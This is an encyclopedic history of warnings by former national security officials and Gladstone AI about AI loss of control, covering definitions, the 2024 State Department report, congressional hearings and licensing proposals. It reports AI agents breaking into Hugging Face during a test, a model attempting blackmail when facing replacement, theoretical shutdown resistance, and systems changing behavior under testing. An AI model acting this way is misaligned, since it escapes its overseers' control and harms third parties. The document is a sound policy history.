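# Former National Security Officials and Warnings of AI Loss of Control in Washington

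## Who carries the warning, and what "loss of control" means

Since 2022 former defense, intelligence and State Department officials, together with firms and research institutes that work on national security, have told Congress and federal agencies that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the autumn of 2022 the State Department hired a small firm, Gladstone AI, to assess the risks of advanced AI, and Gladstone published its report in March 2024. In June 2025 a former Pentagon official gave the warning to a House committee, and that September two senators wrote a definition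 of loss of control into a bill. This history raises the questions of what the people who gave the warning gained from their security backgrounds, and how the warning changed as it passed through institutions that usually deal with hostile states.

### Loss of control and weaponization

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Weaponization, which many writers call misuse, means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Government hackers who have a chatbot write malicious code are weaponizing it, and the chatbot is doing what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists state-linked attackers among those already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

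The nearest real case of loss of control dates from July 2026. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses this case alongside incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported, and stresses that nobody had specifically authorized what the systems did.

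Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", and concluded, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI could not yet do this. The break-in does not meet that definition because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" of August 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also use a strict definition, a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines the term slightly more broadly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately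 constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that may be catastrophic.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets the lowest bar for loss of control. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize it, a system meets the bill's definition if it behaves contrary to human instruction, deviates from established rules, alters its safety constraints without authorization or works beyond its intended scope. The bill lists further grounds, but only the final catch-all mentions harm to humanity. Under that wording the Hugging Face agents plainly qualify, and so would an AI office assistant that deleted a file it was told to keep. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is nearly as broad, counting any case in which developers can no longer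 reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Two people in Washington can therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether loss of control has happened. The threshold also has legal consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, point out that a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also address loss of control.

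People could lose control of AI without it disobeying them. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, distinguished active loss of control, in which systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems too much. Weaponization can also overlap with loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes the case of an individual who deliberately unleashes a powerful system.

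The distinction matters in Washington because it determines which agencies have tools for the problem. The military, the intelligence services and the officials who run export controls (US rules restricting the sale of advanced chips abroad, chiefly to China) work against hostile people and states. They learn an adversary's plans, deter him, or deny him what he needs. Loss of control could begin without an adversary, in an American data center with a loyal staff and a well-guarded model. Testing a system before release, limiting what it can reach, and keeping a reliable way to shut it down would help. These measures look more like preventing a reactor accident than stopping the theft of plutonium. Some security agencies have experience with accidents, which is probably one reason the Hawley–Blumenthal bill assigns evaluation to the Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear stockpile.

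Weaponization is also easier to demonstrate to officials. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conceded that, while there was "hard evidence" of AI's potential for malicious use, there was not yet any for loss of control, and that this made the risk harder for a non-technical audience to grasp. Their institute had run two tabletop exercises, or discussion-based crisis rehearsals, that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. The exercises convinced the institute that policymakers had a real gap in their knowledge of the consequences.

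Speakers in Congress tend to fill that gap with an enemy. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an AI army that has broken loose from human control. He called the army a form of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then said that China, which plays no part in the film, was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He also argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, which is the warning in its original form. At the same hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished the two dangers more carefully. He said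 that people can misuse AI and that AI can also do things its creators never intended. As an example of the second danger, he described a test in which his company's model, on learning that it would be replaced, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Yet he too ended with China: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

### Why advocates wanted new messengers

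Many of the people who first warned Washington about this danger had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. Opponents called them doomers, a dismissive name for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity. In November 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled the charge, he had left the post and started his own political fund. Such a charge shifts the argument from whether speakers are right to who pays them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced the Horizon Institute's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder.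 The same outlet's *From effective altruists to MAGA* later examined the effective altruist origins of Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters.

The ties also helped, since the same money had put sympathetic staff inside government offices. But a fellow in an office could not lead a public warning, and fear alone did not persuade legislators. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had once said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. In Politico's report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he said that being scared was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm". Someone who had assessed threats for a living was better placed to answer him. Jeremie Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, told VentureBeat that the government needed advice independent of "big tech or groups with ideological biases".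 He was describing the market for his own company, but he described the demand well enough. Mark Beall, another founder, made a similar point at the June 2025 hearing, when he said that the country should not be "techno-optimist or doomers".

### Office, contract and institution

In this history, a "national security background" means standing that a person or organization gained from public office, military service, a government contract, or work at a security research institute.

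Beall's standing comes first from his government service. ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography from his time in government published by a nonprofit that brings officials and contractors together, lists him as chief of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon unit that promoted AI across the armed forces. Before that he was a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and he had worked on the Middle East, homeland defense and counterterrorism for the Pentagon's policy office. Later biographies give different titles for what is evidently the same post. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* calls him the first director of the center's strategy and policy directorate and also mentions a spell at Amazon Web Services, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall* calls him the center's inaugural director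 of AI strategy and policy. He now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Brad Carson held higher posts. The U.S. Army lists him as its 31st under secretary, the service's second-ranking civilian, and before that as its general counsel. In 2015 he was also acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness, and the president had nominated him to the permanent post, according to KGOU's *Former Congressman Brad Carson Tapped For Top Pentagon Post* (2015). Carson had earlier served two terms in the House as a Democrat from Oklahoma, so he also had standing on Capitol Hill as a former member. He went on to lead Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on AI policy.

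Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan has the longest record of service. American University Washington College of Law's *Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* describes a 36-year Air Force career, ending in 2020, in which he founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program, and became the first director of the Joint AI Center. Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* gives the same account. Beall and Shanahan both come from the Joint AI Center, whose job was to get AI into use, so it is hard to portray them as opponents of the technology. But running such a program teaches a person much more about how the military buys and uses AI than about whether a future system could escape human direction, and having worked at the same office doesn't establish that Shanahan shares Beall's view on that question.

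Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind Gladstone AI, appear never to have held public office, and they got their standing from a State Department contract. By Jeremie's accounts to VentureBeat and in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the brothers founded several AI start-ups, one with backing from the investor Y Combinator, grew alarmed when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and gave up their company to study the risks. They spent the next year doing research and briefing defense officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, then ran training courses for senior US officials before the State Department commissioned its report. Beall, who founded Gladstone with them, was a former official.

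The last source is an institution. RAND has done research for the US military since the 1940s, and its analysts speak with its reputation behind them whether or not they ever served. The Institute for Security and Technology is a smaller nonprofit that works on cybersecurity, nuclear command systems and AI. Its loss-of-control paper draws on different kinds of authority. Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Ritika Verma are staff policy analysts, while their co-author, Steven Kelly, retired from the FBI as a supervisory special agent and served on the National Security Council staff as senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology. The institute takes no institutional position on what they wrote, and they alone are responsible for it. This is a common rule at research institutes, but readers on Capitol Hill often overlook it.

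### From a briefing to a line of law

These people obtained different levels of access to government, the lowest being a briefing. Briefings usually leave no public trace. Jeremie Harris has said that he and his colleagues briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level officers. An agency that commissions work goes further, because it spends public money and receives a product, though it need not act on it. An invitation to testify puts the warning on the public record. When congressional staff ask an outsider for draft text, someone at least intends to legislate. The highest level is an adopted provision, which must pass committees and both chambers and be signed by the president, or, inside the Pentagon, be approved by someone with authority to issue a binding directive.

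Each step commits the government to more, but a speaker can stop at any of them, and success at one is weak evidence about the next. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took the mention of loss of control in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a sign that policymakers "now view it as a genuine national security concern". That stretches the evidence, because a single senator can introduce a bill and this one had two sponsors. A bill that resembles a witness's proposal also doesn't prove that the witness inspired it, since several groups may have been asking for the same thing.

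The hearing is the step with the clearest written rules. Nobody has a right to testify, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a letter of invitation that sets the subject and may limit the speaking time. Some committees try to hear every reasonable view, while others invite only witnesses who will express a particular one. The minority party normally negotiates for a witness of its own. If the majority refuses, House rules entitle the minority to a day of testimony from people it chooses, but members rarely invoke this right formally and treat it as a backstop, according to the 2025 edition of *House Committee Hearings*. Even then, the chair sets the date and does not have to allow testimony that strays from the announced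 subject. An advocate of loss-of-control policy therefore needs a sponsor on the committee and a hearing whose subject leaves room for the point, such as the June 2025 hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

A former official has some advantages in this process. Committee staff can quickly see from his curriculum vitae what he did in government, and by custom committees often let former members of Congress and former senior officials speak before other witnesses. Carson is both. The House rule, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2015, also requires private witnesses to disclose recent federal grants. That description does not mention money from private foundations.

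## The State Department's commissioned report, 2022–2024

Gladstone AI wrote *Defense in Depth* for the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which usually works to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The report is dated February 26, 2024, and the firm published it on March 11. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through weaponization or loss of control, and they ask the government to license the companies that build it. The report received a great deal of press coverage but led to very little legislation.

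### How the commission came about

Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which broke the news of the report, gives their account of what followed. Many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found the nonproliferation bureau, which has a mandate to work across agencies on dangers from emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed its staff. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract.

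The firm had therefore helped create the demand it later met. That is common in government consulting, but it limits what one can infer from the commission. One team in one bureau thought the question worth $250,000, about a year after Gladstone first approached it. Beall's years at the Pentagon may have helped get the meeting, though neither he nor the brothers say so in these accounts. They describe looking for an office whose responsibilities fitted the problem.

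Accounts date the commission to either October or November 2022 because it had two steps. The bureau issued its tender in October and the contract followed in November, according to public records that TIME consulted. Gladstone uses the tender date in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, and adds that ChatGPT came out a month later. GZERO Media uses the contract date. Harris and colleagues say they developed the plan over thirteen months, which puts its start at about January 2023. They also cite an earlier "Deliverable 2", a survey of AI technologies that they finished that year.

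Sources also disagree about whether Beall was a founder, but he should count as one. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* names only the Harris brothers as founders. The same outlet's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, by a reporter who had interviewed Beall that January, calls him a co-founder and the chief executive at the time. TIME also says the three men founded the firm together. Beall had left by the day of the release, when he launched a political committee, which probably explains why the first article omitted him.

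The three authors spoke to more than 200 people for the report, including officials of the US, British and Canadian governments, staff at cloud computing companies and AI safety organizations, and what they call "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that they also sought out skeptics of AI risk and held workshops at which weapons-of-mass-destruction specialists from several agencies attacked their analysis and recommendations. If the workshops went as he describes, a think tank would have struggled to arrange a similar review, but nobody has published the specialists' conclusions.

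### What the commission meant in law

The contract required Gladstone to deliver a document and the department to pay for it, but gave the recommendations no legal force. The first page states that Gladstone produced the text for the department's review, that the authors are responsible for the contents, and that their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. A State Department official repeated the point to CNN (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that it and other agencies might consult, and that people in the field disagree about how urgent the risk is.

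Some coverage misattributed the report. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) presented a contractor's opinion as the government's, and TweakTown wrote of "the US State Department report". Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* correctly described the government as the funder. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* was strictly accurate, but it credited the whole administration with one bureau's decision. Hot Air also said the government ordered the study when it first took a serious interest in AI, but the Pentagon had set up the Joint AI Center, where Beall once worked, years earlier.

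Some people who were also worried about AI thought the confusion useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes the danger of extinction seriously, reviewed the full text section by section in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He thought the report would do little to persuade an informed skeptic, but that a newcomer might feel it was socially acceptable to take the arguments seriously because they came in a government report.

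The official setting also affected the wording. In a 2025 forum comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI", but did not say who resisted. The executive summary partly supports his account. It uses "AGI" freely but refers throughout to "catastrophic" risks, and mentions only in a footnote that these include human extinction. The full report contains the phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species", which journalists noticed at once. The word "extinction" then appeared in several headlines, including those of TIME and CNN.

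### The argument for loss of control

The report defines loss of control as a possible failure in which a future AI system "could become so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". It links this to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. The evidence for the several steps in this argument varies in quality.

The report begins with what the companies are trying to build, AGI, which Harris and colleagues define as a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. They cite public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind as evidence that the leading companies intended or expected to build such a system by the end of the decade or earlier. These statements show what the companies believed,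 or wanted investors to believe. Egan notes that Harris and colleagues acknowledged that other experts expected AGI much later, and that early regulation could "prove harmful" if AGI came slowly.

The authors then argue that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to resist its operators, whatever its goal. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, so researchers expect advanced systems to act to prevent shutdown. Here the evidence is published research, chiefly "Optimal policies tend to seek power", a 2019 mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across a wide range of goals. They prove that in certain simple environments most goals lead an ideal agent toward positions that keep more options open, whereas being switched off leaves none.

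Edouard Harris had worked on the same question, and in replies to readers of that work he described one machine built to make as many paperclips as possible and another built to make thumbtacks. Both would benefit from first turning the planet into computing hardware, which would help with either goal, and they would act differently only later. In his own small simulations with two agents, one agent learned that being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor was valuable, although in that instance it preferred to keep its own options open. He agreed with a reader that the model was useful for the extreme case, in which the AI learns vastly faster than people do, but much less useful for the period before that. The mathematics also assumes an agent that pursues a fixed goal perfectly, and the proof does not show whether a language model trained on human text would become anything like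 that agent.

The report also argues that current training methods would not prevent a loss of control. It finds "reason to believe" that advanced systems may be uncontrollable if companies build them with present techniques, and that such systems could behave adversarially toward people by default. Jeremie Harris told CNN that a growing body of research at the main AI conferences suggested the same for systems above some threshold of capability. Yet in Mowshowitz's summary, the report concedes that the degree of risk is uncertain and that it must rely on theory because direct evidence is lacking either way. In answer to Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent researchers who thought the risk of extinction very low, the report cites other prominent researchers who disagreed, which shows that the worry was respectable but does not advance the argument.

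Two further claims, that the companies were unprepared and that competition kept them so, rest mainly on interviews with unnamed people. The claim about competition also draws on ordinary economic reasoning. The first company to reach AGI expects to collect most of the profit, so every company has a reason to hurry and little immediate commercial reason to spend on safety. An insider said that staff at one major company had tested newly enhanced autonomous agents without monitoring or controls. Experts at the companies, asked for their private estimates, put the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report describes these estimates as informal and probably biased.

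The most pointed criticism of the report's anonymous sourcing came from Mowshowitz, who agreed with its conclusion. He counted three people behind the claim that the companies had no adequate countermeasures, out of some 200 interviewed. A skeptic could assume that these were the three most worried people, quoted at their most worried. He asked what share of the interviewees thought their own company unprepared, which the report could have included without exposing anyone. He also found the question about 2024 oddly framed, since the result of an election might have global and irreversible effects. When The Washington Times asked which companies had which problems, Gladstone AI said it had to protect its sources. This is a fair reason for leaving out names, but it does not explain the missing percentages.

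No such incident is known to have happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against an estimate of 4%. The estimates are best read as a record of the mood among some AI company employees in 2023.

In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, agreed that there was "certainly" a lot of hype, but said there were also many real threats and thought the plan was good. His judgment is reasonable because several of the measures, such as monitoring the field and training officials, make sense even to someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched.

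*The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion article in The Daily Beast, attacked the people behind the report. It presented the report as part of a wider pattern of effective altruist influence on the government, and noted Edouard Harris's long presence on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated the dangers of AI for years, and his past collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known pessimists. Harris denied being an effective altruist, and the article conceded that the nature of the collaboration was unclear. Mowshowitz wrote that the movement had not funded Gladstone and had no link to it. The evidence suggests that the report's ideas came largely from a community that overlaps with the movement, while the State Department paid for the report. The article also attributed to this community a belief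 that AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity. The report's argument depends on a system being able to plan and having a goal that its makers did not intend, not on its being conscious.

The report considers loss of control only as the result of an alignment failure, a gap that attracted less notice. Mowshowitz objected that this left out the gradual handover of decisions to AI under competitive pressure, which the International AI Safety Report later called passive loss of control, and cases in which someone deliberately sets a system loose. Passive loss of control is harder to describe to an office that tracks weapons, because it involves no attack or malfunction.

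### The argument for weaponization

The weaponization argument needs fewer assumptions than the loss-of-control argument. AI systems could help people design and carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and could direct swarms of robots. Egan quotes a scenario, hypothetical in 2024, from a related Gladstone document in which someone types an order to crash the North American electric grid with an untraceable cyberattack, and the system does so effectively. The same document lists mass disinformation and psychological manipulation among its concerns. As evidence, the report cites its own survey of the technology, a 2022 social media post in which Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted much worse malware within a year or two, and July 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Clark and Amodei were well informed, but neither the post nor the testimony is a study.

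An attacker would also need to get hold of a powerful system, and the report warns that a foreign state could steal one because the companies protect them poorly. The evidence again comes largely from interviews, although the anecdotes here are more specific and easier to believe. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times that employees took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. His brother Edouard described a company security official who was sure that China had stolen nothing, because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared on public rankings. The brothers thought it strange to expect thieves to reveal what they had stolen. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. Edouard Harris also claimed that American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis". Three months earlier, Mowshowitz had pointed out that no case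 of stolen model weights was publicly known. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them has the model.) Both remarks could be true if other secrets were routinely stolen.

A company might also publish its weights. The authors told TIME that they were swayed by how cheaply a user with access to the weights could remove a model's safety features, and Edouard Harris stressed that a company cannot take weights back once it has published them. One insider thought that publishing the weights of a particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad", because the model could "break democracy" if someone used its persuasive abilities to manipulate voters. Mowshowitz expected the insider to be wrong about that model.

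The report uses an analogy with nuclear weapons to connect its arguments about weaponization and loss of control. It says AGI could destabilize global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons", and it calls the risks "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling". This vocabulary came naturally to the nonproliferation bureau and made the problem look like part of the bureau's work. The analogy fits weaponization quite well, because a small number of actors hold a dangerous capability, others want it, and the supply chain for advanced chips, like that for uranium, passes through a few factories that governments can watch. It fits loss of control badly, because protecting a model from theft does not stop the model itself from escaping. The report concedes that the analogy also weakens with time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing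 power. If that continued, the report says, controlling chips might eventually stop working.

Mowshowitz explained why these arguments ran together. He complained that nearly everyone in national security can imagine only a specific and tangible scenario, and that many can imagine only a human enemy. An advocate therefore has to talk about foreign thieves and terrorists, even if he thinks most of the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. Mowshowitz accepted this compromise because either danger justifies many of the right measures.

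### The proposals

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort, that range from emergency steps by the executive branch to a treaty. The executive branch would act first, within one to three years, by setting up an AI Observatory to follow developments at the leading companies, imposing interim safety and security rules on those companies, and forming an interagency task force to enforce them. It would also tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. The plan lists four existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, that could provide the legal power to do this without waiting for Congress, but acknowledges that they might not apply. If the president could not compel the companies, the plan recommends that he ask them to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz saw no prospect of a voluntary pause without much stronger evidence that one was needed.

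Under the chip controls, the government would explore granting export licenses only for chips with a built-in way to detect whether they are being used in a large training run. Licensing would then become a way to enforce limits on AI development abroad. The report also acknowledges that heavy restrictions could encourage foreign chipmakers and reduce American leverage.

The plan's next part would prepare the government for emergencies. Agencies would train their staff, agree on a list of warning signs for AI incidents, and write contingency plans for specific scenarios. Intelligence and defense agencies routinely do these things, and nobody seriously objected to the proposals. Another part would fund research into safety and alignment and set technical standards. The plan distinguishes research on openly available models, which everyone could share, from work that needs access to the companies'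 own systems and from classified work. It also cautions that a test cannot prove that a system lacks a capability, that a company can rig its own tests, and that a capable enough system might notice it is being tested and change its behavior.

The fourth part, addressed to Congress, contains most of what the press found shocking. It would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licenses. Developers would need permission to train and release models above one threshold of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise the thresholds as evidence of safety built up, or lower them if it found dangerous abilities in existing models.

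The report uses a "breakout timeline" to work out where to set such limits. In arms control, this is the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to equal the best existing one. The report's example targets a breakout timeline of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

A rough calculation, which is not Gladstone's, shows how strict that is. Training time equals the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful speed of each chip. Mowshowitz uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. A reader who commented on his review assumed that an Nvidia H100, the leading chip at the time, could perform 989 trillion operations a second on paper and about a third of that in training. At that speed, roughly 1,350 chips could complete the training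 in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds. The same reader put Meta's holding at 350,000 chips. To guarantee 18 months' warning, governments would have had to control who could assemble quite modest clusters, which explains why the plan reaches so far into the supply chain.

The full report illustrates the licensing system with four tiers. In Mowshowitz's reading they worked as follows.

| Tier | Training compute (operations) | Treatment in the example | Models of the time |
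|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Largely free; developers could presumably publish weights | Most AI projects |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developer must test the model; a score of 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moves it to Tier 3 | Not given |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developer must secure the weights, whose leak counts as an irreversible event | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and, narrowly, Inflection-2 |

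The top threshold would have banned models that the public was already using. TIME reported it differently, as just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini. The outside estimate puts GPT-4 slightly over the threshold, but OpenAI has not published the true figure. Mowshowitz, who supported licensing in principle, called the thresholds far too low. He would have started the secure tier no lower than 10²⁵, and more realistically at 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order already required companies to report their training runs. He would have banned nothing below 10²⁷.

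Edouard Harris replied under the review that all the numbers were examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds. None was a recommendation, he wrote, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. The text includes this caveat in several places, and TIME had reported the cut-off as an example. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so authors should pick examples they would be willing to enact. He was right politically, because the idea that Washington might outlaw GPT-4 was much more memorable than any disclaimer. Readers also noted that any legal limit on the number of operations would push companies to get more capability out of each one, making the count a poorer guide to danger.

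Greg Allen, who directed work on AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs. Existing policy used compute thresholds to trigger reporting, and he expected that to continue unless there was an outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold. By October 2026, there had been incidents that might have counted as such a shock, but federal law still did not ban large training runs.

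The report also recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty, and suggested that the new agency explore blocking research papers that make training more efficient. It acknowledged that blocking papers might hurt the US industry and prove unworkable. Edouard Harris, who called open source "overall massively positive for the world", said he and his co-authors had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to restricting it. Allen sympathized with the concern but asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe, out of reach of American law.

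The legal regime would also make developers liable for breaching a duty of care to prevent accidental harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's computers, and guard their weights. Developers that chose to enter the licensed tier would be protected from strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it took every precaution. Criminal penalties would apply to the worst violations, such as ignoring an order to stop. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a license, order a company to halt particular work, or impose a general moratorium. A company could sue for its losses if the order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the label "emergency powers" but wanted the government to have something of the kind.

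In the last part of the plan, the United States would build agreement among allies, write the safeguards into international law, and found an International AI Agency, resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. A separate group of supplier countries would limit the spread of advanced chips. Mowshowitz looked for an explanation of why China would sign, or of how the system would work without it, and found neither. The plan needed to address this because it would freeze American companies at the level of GPT-4, and the rivalry with China was the main reason Washington gave for not freezing them.

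The report did answer the more general objection that regulation would make America less competitive. It argued that its rules would affect only a few companies and that better security would protect the American lead by keeping secrets from rivals. It also accepted that preventing a company from risking everyone's safety must slow that company down somewhat. According to Mowshowitz, the report left out the argument he considered strongest and conservatives make most often, that governments regulate badly and large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. This was a serious omission in a proposal for a new federal agency with licensing powers and criminal sanctions.

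### What became of the proposals

Asked about the report, Biden White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson praised the president's existing executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, according to Egan. The State Department never told TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list of monitored risks, although the department had commissioned the report to inform that decision.

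Gladstone AI's list of officials it says it briefed is long and mostly anonymous. The clearest named account is from Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who credited the firm with bringing the department's leadership "up to speed" on advanced AI well before ChatGPT appeared. His statement comes from a Gladstone AI press release promoting a policy guide for Congress, so it is an endorsement that the firm chose to publish. It supports the claim that the briefings happened and that at least one recipient valued them, but Bunnell does not mention any rule or program that followed.

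Most government policies that resembled the plan came before it. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the same month that the bureau issued its tender. The reporting threshold and the AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing and standards, both came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered the report. The report may have helped officials who already favored such steps, but no agency has publicly credited it with an adopted measure. Congress did not create the licensing agency, and neither the criminal penalties for publishing weights nor the international agency was adopted.

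After the change of administration, federal policy moved away from Gladstone's proposals. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, and to sell allies complete packages of American AI hardware and software. Gladstone had wanted restraints in all three areas. In December 2025 an executive order set up a process for identifying state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and a month later the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge them in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. Gladstone's modest proposals about warning signs and contingency plans survived best, and other organizations took them up from 2025.

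The commission seems to have helped the firm's reputation more than its plan. When Gladstone published a second report in April 2025, on the security of AI companies, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) remarked on its "extraordinary inside access" and attributed this to the firm's relationship with the federal government. Opinion inside the agencies had also shifted. Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that whole offices took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 one would have been lucky to find a single believer. He named *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as the biggest turning point, rather than his own commissioned report.

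## From extinction warning to rivalry with China, 2024–2025

Five weeks after Gladstone AI published its plan, four senators proposed their own system for licensing advanced AI, which did not address loss of control. Over the following year, a congressional commission, three prominent technology figures and Gladstone itself each wrote about AI as a contest between the United States and China. The commission's recommendation did not address loss of control either. The technology figures described it as a reason for a country to sabotage its rival's AI, and Gladstone described it as a fault that could ruin an American weapon.

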